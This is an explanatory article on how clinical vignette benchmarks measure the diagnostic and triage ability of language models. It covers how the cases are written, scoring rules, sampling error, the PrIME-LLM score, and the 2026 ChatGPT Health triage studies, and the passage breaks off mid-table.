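# Clinical vignette benchmarks for language models, and how well they measure diagnostic ability

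## What is a clinical vignette benchmark, and how is one made?

A clinical vignette is a short written account of a real or invented patient that gives a reader enough information to reach a diagnosis or a decision about care. A clinical vignette benchmark is a fixed set of vignettes with a reference answer for each and a scoring rule. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare doctors, diagnostic software and, since late 2022, large language models, which are programs such as ChatGPT that learn from very large amounts of text and reply in ordinary prose. In a typical test, researchers give a model one case at a time, ask what is wrong with the patient, and report the share of correct answers. Claims that a model diagnoses as well as or better than a doctor often rest on such tests.

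Health researchers also use vignettes to study doctors. *Methods of Observing Variations in Physicians' Decisions* describes surveys in which physicians read a narrative of a hypothetical patient and answer one or more questions about that patient's care. A benchmark adds an answer key with a reference diagnosis for each case, which can come from whoever wrote the case, a panel of clinicians or the patient's later course. Some benchmarks require a single answer, and others require a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the findings. Many also require triage, a judgement of how urgently the patient needs care. The cases are nearly always static, meaning that the wording and findings are the same every time and the model receives all of them, at once or in set stages.

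Several other kinds of medical text resemble clinical vignettes but differ in format or purpose. A licensing-exam question often opens with a vignette, but it usually offers a handful of answers to choose from, and it may ask about a drug's mechanism or the next test to order. A published case report can run to several pages, and journals favour unusual or instructive cases. The best-known reports are the clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert reasons through a difficult real case before the journal gives the confirmed diagnosis. Many people write a hospital record over hours or weeks, for colleagues and for billing rather than as a puzzle. It contains repetitions, contradictions and pages of normal results, and sometimes nobody ever settles on a diagnosis. Benchmark makers have drawn on all of these sources, so the categories overlap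 in practice.

### An invented case

Take an invented patient, written up in the usual way:

> A 58-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with shortness of breath that began suddenly three hours ago. She has a sharp pain on the right side of her chest, worse when she breathes in. Two days ago she came home on a 13-hour flight. She has no history of heart or lung disease and takes no regular medicines. Her pulse is 108 beats per minute, her blood pressure 126/78 mm Hg, her temperature 37.1 °C and her oxygen saturation 92% on room air. Her left calf is swollen and tender, and her breath sounds are clear and equal on both sides. What is the most likely diagnosis, and how soon does she need care?

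The reference diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs, usually from a vein in the leg. The reference triage is emergency care.

Her age in line 1 makes a clot or a heart attack more likely than it would be at 20, and the sudden onset counts against pneumonia and most heart failure, which tend to develop more slowly. Pain that sharpens with each breath suggests an irritated lung lining more than a heart muscle short of blood. The flight is the most obvious clue for anyone who learned medicine from textbooks, because hours of sitting slow blood flow in the legs, where a clot can form. Line 4 lists only what she doesn't have, which rules out the easy explanation that an old asthma or heart condition has flared up. Her fast heart rate and low oxygen in line 5 show how urgent the case is more than they distinguish an embolism from other diagnoses. Line 6 gives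 the probable source of the clot, while the clear, equal breath sounds make pneumonia and a collapsed lung less likely. Line 7 sets the task of naming one diagnosis, and the test would be easier if the task were to name ten possible ones.

Every line in this case is relevant to the diagnosis. A real patient might also mention the cold she caught on the plane or the knee she twisted in March, and a nurse might record two different oxygen readings ten minutes apart. The case writer left out such irrelevant or conflicting details before the test began.

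### How a set is written

Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) compiled a much-used set of 45 vignettes to test 23 symptom checkers in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*. Symptom checkers are websites and apps that take a person's symptoms and return possible diagnoses, advice on where to seek care, or both. Researchers later gave the same vignettes to language models.

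Making a benchmark starts with a list of conditions. Semigran and colleagues sorted theirs by urgency, with 15 that need emergency care (such as pulmonary embolism), 15 for which a non-emergency visit is reasonable (such as a middle-ear infection) and 15 that people can look after themselves (such as a viral cold). Equal groups are convenient for comparison, but the mix of cases also affects the overall score. The symptom checkers they tested gave appropriate triage advice in 80% of evaluations of emergency cases, 55% of non-emergency cases and 33% of self-care cases, or 57% overall. The same symptom checkers would have scored lower overall on a set with a larger share of self-care cases.

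Cases may also need to be adapted to the country where they are used. For *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, a British team that included a general practitioner, a pharmacist and an emergency consultant kept 44 of the 45 cases, dropped Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection of the Americas, and added six of their own. There is no firm rule for how many cases are enough. *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* reports that published evaluations of symptom checkers have used from 3 to 400. That study stopped at 72, or 24 for each of three reproductive health conditions, because a typical presentation of one disease allows only so many variations before the cases repeat.

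The next step is to write the cases. Semigran and colleagues took theirs from materials for teaching health professionals and from a medical website with content by physicians, according to *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis*. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*, Hammoud and colleagues (2024) produced 400 cases from licensing-exam and medical-website material, filling in the same components for each, including age and sex, chief complaints, history and absent findings. An author who works this way starts with the disease and infers the findings it should cause, so the resulting patient tends to resemble a textbook case.

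Vignettes can also be adapted from real patients' cases. The 2025 study *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* used vignettes from patients whose triage had gone wrong and whose cases had reached the regulatory authorities. Most earlier work on digital triage relied on artificial or simulated cases, according to the study. Its own sample is not typical either, because triage had gone wrong in every case, but it contains the sort of difficulty that a textbook author would not think to invent.

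The original wording of the Semigran cases shows traces of their sources. The cases are reproduced in an appendix to *Computer-assisted diagnosis*, a later study in which members of the same group tested ChatGPT on them, mostly using its version of December 15, 2022. One sore-throat case ends with the patient's score on a clinical checklist and the treatment that follows from it. A back-pain case includes the remark that 82% of physicians in a study recommended an MRI scan. The tetanus case describes the man as having signs of generalised tetanus, which leaves little to diagnose. The pulmonary embolism case resembles that of the woman who had been on a long flight, with surgery and bed rest in place of the flight. A 65-year-old man is suddenly short of breath a week after a hip replacement, with chest pain on breathing in and a swollen calf.

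After writing a vignette, authors cut details they consider distracting, which is a medical judgement. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of 36 patient cases, suggests how much that judgement varies. Three physicians marked the findings in a subset of the cases. When asked to list every clinical finding, all three picked out 91% of them on average. When asked to pick the findings likely to matter for the diagnosis, all three agreed on only 20%, and half of the selected findings were picked by only one physician. Two competent authors shortening the same record could therefore easily produce different vignettes, one perhaps much easier to diagnose than the other.

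Authors also rewrite cases to suit the test-taker. For the ChatGPT study, the group turned the clinical prose into questions from a patient or relative and removed laboratory and imaging results. The case of the man with the embolism became a question from a worried wife about "my 65-year-old husband", and it no longer included his pulse, blood pressure or oxygen saturation. The rewrite of a heart-attack case omitted the electrocardiogram, which had nearly given away the answer. Rewriting can also introduce mistakes. In the sore-throat case, the physician had seen tonsillar exudates, a coating on the tonsils that is common in throat infections, but the patient's version describes "an abscess in the back of my throat", which is a different and more serious finding.

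Other teams have had to add detail. Before Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) ran the 45 cases through 22 apps in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, two physicians on the team added details that the apps ask for but the vignettes often lack, such as when the main complaint began and how bad the pain was. Two studies that report results on "the Semigran vignettes" may therefore have used noticeably different text.

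Next, the authors set the correct answer for each case. This can go wrong even with an invented patient, whose disease the author chose before writing the case. *Importance of Patient History* excluded three of the 45 Semigran cases because they had no single distinct diagnosis. Triage answers are harder to set because no laboratory test can confirm how urgently a patient needed care. The group that tested ChatGPT acknowledged that their urgency categories were subjective and that other clinicians might disagree, and they printed their reasoning under each case. The British team set its triage answers by committee, with the help of national guidance, and noted that tools from other countries do not always follow that guidance. An app could therefore lose marks for advice that is correct in its own country.

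Finally, clinicians who did not write the case review it. Hammoud and colleagues kept a vignette only if at least five of seven independent primary care physicians approved it. For the reproductive health set, separate groups of general practitioners created the cases, entered them into the software and classified them, so that nobody assessed their own work. In *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance*, El-Osta and colleagues (2022) had three independent general practitioners interpret 139 vignettes that already had answers.

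Another option is to set a numerical threshold for agreement. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *ETEK additional triage scenarios for education* (2024) separates scenarios for training triage nurses by how consistently raters classified them. Scenarios with agreement above 70% are suitable for assessment, and the rest are for teaching and discussion. This is sensible for an exam, where a candidate deserves a defensible mark, but it also removes from the assessment the cases on which competent people disagree. The reproductive health researchers deliberately included borderline presentations because people often do not fit textbook descriptions. Their approach seems closer to what a test of diagnosis should contain, though its answer key is easier to dispute.

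### Why vignettes became the standard

This history usually starts with a 1959 article in *Science* by Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI's o1-preview model with hundreds of physicians. They credit the 1959 article with making complex diagnostic cases the gold standard for medical computing systems, "a standard that has held ever since".

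The article was mainly about reasoning, however. In *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited* (1999), Fieschi and Gouvernet summarise how Ledley and Lusted broke diagnosis into finding the possible diseases by symbolic logic, ranking them by probability, and choosing the action with the highest expected utility. Their model takes in all the symptoms together and leaves out how the doctor obtained them. Fieschi and Gouvernet considered this the model's most important limitation, and connected the early approach with the computers of the period, which processed data in batches and could not hold a step-by-step exchange. Static vignettes also supply the findings all at once, although computers no longer require this.

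INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh program covering all of internal medicine, was one of the first diagnostic programs to be carefully evaluated on published cases. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe a knowledge base of more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 possible findings, built over 15 person-years. They tested the program on CPCs from 1969 because they had used none of that year's cases while developing it. They reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base, since the program could not diagnose a disease it had no profile for. A user then entered the findings that the expert discussant had seen, in the program's vocabulary and without indicating the order in which they had appeared.

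The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. Counting firm conclusions and correct first choices on an unresolved list, INTERNIST-1 got 25 right, the hospital's clinicians 28 and the expert discussants 35. That was a remarkable result for a program built on hand-assigned weights, but excluding 23 cases made it look better than it was, because doctors also have to diagnose patients whose diseases are missing from the program's index. Miller and colleagues were more cautious than many of their successors, writing that CPCs should not be used to validate a program for clinical use and that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use anyway.

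By the 1990s such programs were on sale. For *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994) asked ten expert clinicians to write 105 summaries of difficult cases from actual patients. The team entered these summaries, which it did not publish, into Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. The programs found the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases. The researchers also assessed the completeness and relevance of each program's suggestions, which the rate of correct diagnoses does not measure. On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses the experts had thought reasonable, but each added about two per case that the experts had not considered and accepted as relevant. An average of 19% to 37% of a program's suggestions were relevant, so a physician had to sort through many irrelevant ones to find them.

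Schmieding and colleagues describe short fictitious cases as a common first approach to testing symptom checkers, and trace the method to earlier tests of physicians and of decision software for professionals. In their study, a research assistant with no clinical training entered 45 cases into 22 apps over about half a year, producing 796 triage evaluations. The same job takes minutes with a language model. Because no patients are involved, nobody is harmed when the software mistakes an embolism for a pulled muscle, and researchers don't need access to confidential records.

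Identical cases also allow comparisons that are rare in ordinary practice, because two doctors seldom see the same patient in the same state. Semigran's group later gave 43 vignettes to physicians to get a physician baseline, which is the score of doctors on the same cases under stated conditions. The 2019 review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* reports that the physicians put the correct diagnosis first 72.1% of the time, against 34% for the symptom checkers. Marking is quick because the answers exist in advance, whereas a real patient may go home with "chest pain, cause unclear" and never come back. A set can also include as many cases as its writers like of a rare disease such as tetanus, which few emergency departments in rich countries see often enough to use in a test.

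A fixed case with a known answer is also easy to copy, and once it is online it can end up in a language model's training data. Contamination is the presence of test cases, their answers or close paraphrases in that data. A contaminated model may succeed by recalling a specific text instead of working out the answer. People can look up answers too. *Older Adult Experience of Online Diagnosis*, a 2014 study of how older people search for a diagnosis, combined symptom descriptions from several websites so that a Google search would not lead straight back to one of them.

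The other difficulty is validity, the extent to which a score supports the conclusion that people draw from it. Content validity is how well the cases cover what the test is meant to measure. If none of 45 cases has a patient with two diseases at once, the score cannot show how a model handles such patients. Construct validity is the extent to which the score reflects diagnostic reasoning rather than something else that raises marks, such as recall or spotting a telltale detail like the flight in line 3. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles the setting in which people will use the software. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (2026) reports the common criticism that vignettes fall short here because they describe idealised, unambiguous patients, some with conditions for which hardly anyone would consult an app, such as recurrent mouth ulcers that the patient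 already recognises. El-Osta and colleagues went further and judged vignettes inherently limited as a benchmark for symptom checkers.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance on the task of interest. Establishing it requires measuring that performance, however carefully the cases are written. Miller and colleagues wrote that INTERNIST-1, once they had improved it, would need a prospective trial comparing it with clinicians on diagnostic accuracy, cost effectiveness and danger to the patient.

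## What does a score mean, and how much depends on the scoring rule and answer format?

A score on a vignette benchmark depends on what the researchers counted as correct, how many cases they used and what form of answer they allowed. Changing any of these can move the score by more than the gap between two competing models.

### Scoring one answer

Suppose three models list possible diagnoses for the invented woman with the pulmonary embolism. Model A lists only pulmonary embolism. Model B lists, in order, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, a collapsed lung, a heart attack and pleurisy (inflammation of the lung lining). Model C lists deep vein thrombosis (a clot in the leg), then pleurisy, then a strained muscle.

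| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Top-5 | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Bond score (0 to 5) | 5 | 5 | Depends on the grader |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis comes first on the model's list, and top-k accuracy is the share in which it appears anywhere in the first k. Model B's answer is wrong under top-1 scoring, even though a doctor reading its list would probably order the right scan. Under top-5 scoring, it does as well as Model A, which put the reference diagnosis first. Increasing k can raise a score but never lower it, so one model's top-10 accuracy is not comparable with another's top-1 accuracy.

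For the Bond score, a grader reads the whole list and rates it from 0 to 5, with 5 for the exact diagnosis and 4 for something very close. Researchers often count a 4 or a 5 as a success. Model C's list is hard to grade under this rule. The woman does have a clot in her leg, and a doctor who acted on that answer would probably check her lungs too. But the list leaves out the condition that could kill her tonight. One grader might give it a 4 and another a lower score, so whether the model passes may depend on the grader.

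The scoring rule matters just as much on real cases. In a 2026 *Science* paper comparing an OpenAI o1 model with physicians, Brodeur and colleagues tested the model on 143 CPCs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the model put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases and somewhere on its list in 78.3%. Counting near misses as well raises the score for the same answers to 97.9%.

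*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by the commentator allenlimd, criticises the *Science* paper because the Bond score does not penalise long lists. The prompt told the model that its list could be any length, and a correct diagnosis anywhere on it earned full marks. On 101 cases also used in an earlier study of physicians, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis first 66.3% of the time and in its first ten 81.2% of the time, so nine more guesses added about 15 percentage points. (The 52% above comes from a different selection of cases.)

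Those extra guesses have some value. A doctor with a puzzling patient may want ten ideas, and a rare disease in seventh place can prompt a test that nobody had considered. But somebody has to read the other nine, which was already the difficulty with the four diagnostic programs that Berner and colleagues tested in 1994. It is also unfair to compare a model's long list with the three diagnoses a busy doctor wrote down.

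Checklists, or rubrics, have a similar weakness. Brodeur and colleagues also used the Grey Matters cases, which test decisions about managing a patient. Their paper's most-quoted result is that o1-preview scored 89% on these cases and physicians scored 34%. One question, about unexplained weight loss, offered 19 points spread over 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis and screening for food insecurity each earned one point, and unnecessary tests lost no points. In another experiment, graders rated test plans from 0 to 2. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn disease, an inflammation of the bowel, o1-preview's plan scored 1, for "helpful", even though it proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy and four specialist consultations.

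allenlimd argues that such rubrics explain much of the model's lead, and points out that the lead was small or absent where the task called for a focused answer, such as naming the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. That pattern fits the explanation without proving it, because the tasks differed in more than their scoring. The physicians' 34% also came from an earlier publication with its own graders.

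Teaching cases often use select-all questions instead. Suppose the question about the woman's case listed six conditions, and the model had to select those a doctor should still consider before any test results arrive. In the answer key, pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, a collapsed lung and a heart attack are possible, and asthma and a panic attack are ruled out. A model that ticks only the first three misses the heart attack but gets the other five decisions right. It scores 83% with partial credit but zero with all-or-nothing credit, the same as a model that ticked only the panic attack.

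Someone also has to decide whether a free-text answer matches the key. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) gave 507 Kenyan vignettes to local clinicians and five models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and had physicians grade the answers. The physicians did not know the source of each answer, and rated it on a five-point scale in 11 areas, including accuracy, safety and suitability to the setting. Checking answers against a key would miss most of these areas. Grading by physicians takes a lot of their time, so many teams use medical students or another language model instead. A language model can grade thousands of answers in an afternoon, but may share the mistakes of the model it grades. Teams usually report how often two graders agreed, which shows whether the grading was consistent,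 but both graders can be wrong in the same way.

### Sampling error

Even with a perfect grader, a score depends on which cases are in the set. If a model's long-run accuracy on some kind of case is p, and researchers test it on n such cases, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Semigran and colleagues compiled a set of 45 cases. For a score of 80% on a set that size, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/45), or about 0.06, so the model's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 92%.

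The interval shrinks slowly as the set grows. It is about 4 points either way with 400 cases, the size of the set by Hammoud and colleagues, and narrowing it to 3 points takes nearly 700. It widens quickly when researchers split a set into subgroups. Only 15 of the 45 Semigran cases are emergencies, where mistakes do the most harm, and a score of 80% on those 15 has an interval of about 20 points either way.

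Testing two models on the same cases reduces the uncertainty about which is better, since an unusually hard case is hard for both, but often only slightly. Suppose one model gets 36 of 45 cases right (80%) and another gets 32 (71%), and they differ on 12 cases, with the first right on eight and the second on four. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 39% of the time. A ranking based on a nine-point gap in a set this small could easily reverse with another 45 cases.

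Running the same cases again does not solve this problem. Language models can give different replies to identical questions, and repeated runs average out that variation without adding new cases. A study with thousands of responses may cover only a few dozen cases, and sometimes only two.

The formula also assumes that the cases are a random sample of the kind of case the result is meant to cover, but nobody samples vignettes at random from a population of patients. The interval therefore accounts only for chance variation in which similar cases were chosen, and the uncertainty about performance on patients is larger than it shows.

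### Twenty-one models on 29 cases

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, April 2026) shows how much scores for the same answers can differ under two scoring rules. The researchers tested 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and xAI. The oldest included Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newest included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. The analyses were run in 2025, so the results cover only models from that year and earlier.

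The 29 cases came from the MSD Manual, a medical reference that publishes peer-reviewed teaching cases online, so models may have seen them in training. Each case presents the patient's history, examination and test results in stages, with select-all questions of five types: differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management, and miscellaneous. The models could still see the earlier parts of the case at each stage, and they received the next findings however well they had answered the previous question. Each model went through every case three times, giving 258 responses per model per run and 16,254 in total. Nine medical students scored the responses, with one student per response.

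Rao and colleagues turned off web search and any optional reasoning setting, which makes a model work through a problem at length before it answers. They did this to compare the base models on equal terms, and they describe the results as a baseline rather than the best the models can do. The choice probably matters, because even with those settings off, the eleven of the 21 models that their developers had optimised for reasoning did better than the other ten. Someone who used GPT-5 with reasoning on in 2025 was using a different system from the one in this study, and very likely a better one.

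Average accuracy across all questions ranged from 0.81 for the weakest models to 0.90 for the strongest. However, HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* reports that every model had a failure rate above 0.80 on differential diagnosis, compared with less than 0.40 on final diagnosis. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the information, but fell short on differential diagnosis in more than 80% of attempts. The press release does not give the researchers' definition of failure.

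The two sets of numbers are compatible because they come from different scoring rules. For the failure rate, Rao and colleagues counted a question as failed unless the model included every correct option and no incorrect ones. Their accuracy figure is an average proportion correct, which allows partial credit. Their article doesn't explicitly say how partial credit was calculated, but its predecessor, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), does. It treated a question about a list of possible tests as a series of separate decisions and gave the model a point each time it agreed with the manual about one of them.

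All-or-nothing credit can turn decent accuracy on individual options into a high failure rate. Peter Attia's *clinical performance of ai models*, a commentary on the 2026 study, puts accuracy on differential diagnosis at around 75%. If a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right with probability 0.75⁶, or 0.18, and so fails 82% of such questions. At 90% accuracy on four options, it would fail 34%. This is only a rough check, because real questions vary in length and a model's decisions about related diseases are not independent, but the results are close to both published failure rates.

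The study's regression supports the same conclusion. On the accuracy measure, models scored 8 points lower on differential diagnosis than on diagnostic testing and 13 points higher on final diagnosis than on testing, a gap of 21 points between differential and final diagnosis. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the gap was at least 40 points, with failure rates above 0.80 for differential diagnosis and below 0.40 for final diagnosis.

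Which rule is better depends on the mistake. Suppose a model leaves the heart attack off the woman's list and gets everything else right. A score of 83% makes the omission look minor, even though it could harm her. The strict rule gives that list zero, but it also gives zero to a list that adds one harmless and unlikely condition, or that keeps asthma when the case's author had crossed it off. The failure rate counts all these mistakes the same way, so it doesn't show whether a model's lists were too short, too long or merely different from the manual's.

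Rao and colleagues write that language models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers where clinicians keep several possibilities open. That may be true, but the failure rate isn't evidence for it, because it counts extra options and missing options equally. The 2023 study noted the opposite fault in some answers about testing and treatment, where ChatGPT recommended more than necessary.

The study by Rao and colleagues also has no physician baseline, and they say it was not designed to compare models with clinicians. Yet a failure rate of 80% is alarming only if doctors would do much better. They might, but physicians often disagree about which findings in a case matter, as the 2025 study of 36 patient cases showed, and they might also fail often if they had to match the MSD Manual's answer on every option.

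With partial credit, the comparison over time looks more encouraging than it does in the press release. The 2023 study by Rao and colleagues tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) on the 36 MSD cases then available. It scored 60.3% on differential diagnosis and 76.9% on final diagnosis. If Attia's figure of about 75% is right, the 2024 and 2025 models did about as well on differentials as ChatGPT had on final diagnoses. The sets of cases differ slightly, so the size of the gain is approximate. Differential diagnosis was the weakest area both times.

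### A score made from an area

Rao and colleagues argue that average accuracy hides uneven performance, and propose a new measure, the Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs (PrIME-LLM). They plot a model's accuracy on a radar plot, which has five axes spreading out from a centre, one for each type of question, and join the points to make a five-sided shape. The score is the area of that shape divided by the area for a perfect model.

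With equally spaced axes, neighbouring axes are 72° apart. Two neighbouring accuracies a and b form a triangle with the centre, and the area of that triangle is ½ab sin 72°. The whole shape consists of five such triangles. For a perfect model every accuracy is 1, so its area is five times ½ sin 72°. Dividing one by the other cancels the ½ sin 72°, which leaves

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

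The PrIME-LLM score is the average product of accuracies on neighbouring axes. If a model has the same accuracy on every axis, its score is that accuracy squared, so 90% accuracy on every axis gives a score of 0.81. Readers who mistake the scores for percentages of correct answers will underestimate the models.

Rao and colleagues present PrIME-LLM's wider separation between models as an advantage. Accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, while PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. (Elsewhere in the article, the lowest scorer is Claude 3.5 Haiku.) But squaring the accuracies is enough to produce a similar spread. The squares of 0.81 and 0.90 are 0.66 and 0.81, a difference of 0.15, compared with 0.14 for the published PrIME-LLM scores.

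Squaring also enlarges the errors. Near an accuracy of 0.85, a one-point error becomes an error of about 1.7 points in the square, so the models are no easier to tell apart. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, which Rao and colleagues report in the same passage where they write that plain accuracy obscures important differences.

The area formula behind the PrIME-LLM score can penalise uneven models very little. Attia gives the example of a model that averages 85% but scores only 50% in one of the five domains of clinical reasoning, and suggests that its score would suffer. If the other four accuracies are equal, each must be 93.75%, and the formula gives 0.715. That is less than one point out of 100 below the 0.7225 for a model that scores 85% in every domain.

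The penalty can even become a bonus. Take three models that all average 84%:

| Accuracy on the five axes, in order | PrIME-LLM |
|---|---|
| 0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.706 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 1, 1, 1 | 0.712 |
| 0.6, 1, 0.6, 1, 1 | 0.680 |

The accuracies in the middle row are much less even than those in the row above, but the model scores higher. The bottom row has the same accuracies as the middle row, in different positions. Whoever draws the plot chooses the order of the axes, and there is no medical reason to put management next to final diagnosis rather than opposite it.

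The reason is that the score equals the square of the average accuracy plus the average product of neighbouring areas' deviations from that average. Two weak areas side by side raise the score because their deviations are both negative and multiply to a positive number, while a weak area next to a strong one lowers it.

For the models in this study, the correction hardly matters. It is about −0.0005 when calculated from the regression's average differences between question types, taken in the order the article lists them. Other orders could change the result by up to about half a percentage point. Individual models may be more uneven than the average, but on these figures PrIME-LLM is very nearly the square of plain accuracy, with the five question types weighted equally. Readers would learn much more about where a model is weak from the five separate accuracies.

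The study's small error bars show how consistent each model is with itself across three runs of the same 29 cases. Standard errors for accuracy were no larger than 0.02, and Grok 4's PrIME-LLM score varied only between 0.77 and 0.79. A different set of 29 cases could shift the scores much more. For a plain right-or-wrong score of 80% on 29 cases, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, and partial credit would narrow it only somewhat. The study also counted three runs of one model as three separate observations when it tested the difference between reasoning models, which had an average PrIME-LLM score of 0.76, and the others, which averaged 0.67. The difference may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published p-value of about 2 in a trillion suggests.

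### Letters or free text

The answer format, as well as the scoring rule, can affect a model's result. For example, a model can do worse on multiple-choice exam questions when researchers remove the choices. In triage, the argument in 2026 was about whether offering choices could make a model look dangerous.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a ChatGPT feature for consumers' health questions, on January 7, 2026. From January 9 to 11, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it through the ordinary web interface. According to their study log, the underlying model was a version of gpt-5-mini with reasoning. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. They tested each of these 60 vignettes under 16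 conditions, for a total of 960 conversations. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care.

Each message was in the first person, with headings such as "About me" and "My situation", and included an instruction to base the answer only on the message. The tool had to reply with an explanation of at most 150 words, a percentage for its confidence, and one letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency room now. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question. Three physicians had independently set the answers using clinical guidelines, and agreed closely. They accepted only one letter for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring letters for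 the other half, which included a suspected clot in the leg.

The tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than was needed. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), describes this as more than half of the cases that physicians had judged to need emergency care. The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, all to two scenarios. The tool under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32.

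An interval that treated the 64 responses as independent would be about 12 points either way, which is far too narrow because the responses covered only two clinical problems. The tool did badly on one and fairly well on the other, so a third emergency could have moved the average a lot in either direction. A reviewer made this point in the published peer review file, adding that the tool had not faced 960 separate tests if the variations hardly changed its answers.

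After an earlier round of review, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room in all 128 responses to these cases. Including them lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, or 33 of 192, which shows how much the headline rate depended on which emergencies were counted. But 17% isn't a better estimate for emergencies in general, because the researchers chose the added cases as classic presentations and tested them on January 27, possibly on a newer version of the tool.

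The emergencies were also a small part of the results. Among vignettes with a single correct letter, the tool was right in 66% of responses, advised too little urgency in 9% and too much in 25%. For patients who could safely have stayed at home, it recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of responses, and in 95% when vital signs and test results were left out. The tool was therefore often too cautious as well, which an under-triage rate alone doesn't measure.

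Still, the asthma result is hard to dismiss. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the fuller version, low oxygen and a raised carbon dioxide level suggested that respiratory failure was approaching. In the explanations that Ramaswamy and colleagues print, the tool noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and was not straining to breathe, then chose C, seeing a doctor within two days. Several of these explanations recommended prompt evaluation or treatment, and one described the patient as "unstable". None of the four answer options was to be seen the same day without going to the emergency room. A model that would have advised treatment within a few hours had to choose between C and going to the emergency room immediately, and the score recorded only that choice.

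Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (March 2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, suspected that the evaluation format was the main cause of the triage failures. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested five general models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 17 scenarios, including an asthma attack and a case of diabetic ketoacidosis. In one experiment, they gave each model the same asthma case 50 times, asking it to answer with one of four letters in 25 runs and in free text in the other 25.

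When answering with letters, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 replies, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it every time. The two Claude models recommended it every time under both conditions. In a smaller experiment, adding other restrictions to the prompt one at a time, such as a word limit or a ban on clarifying questions, made no comparable difference. For that case and those three models, an evaluator using letters would therefore have reported a dangerous failure that a patient reading the free-text advice would not have seen.

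The rest of the evidence in the same paper is less favourable to the idea that letters explain the 52%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also took the original prompts that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released, and ran them with and without the exam-style instructions. For the asthma prompt, the results went the other way:

| Model | New asthma case, letters | New asthma case, free text | Original asthma prompt, letters | Original prompt, exam instructions removed |
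|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 | Emergency | Less urgent, both runs |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 | Emergency | Emergency once, less urgent once |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | Less urgent | Less urgent, both runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | Less urgent | Less urgent, both runs |
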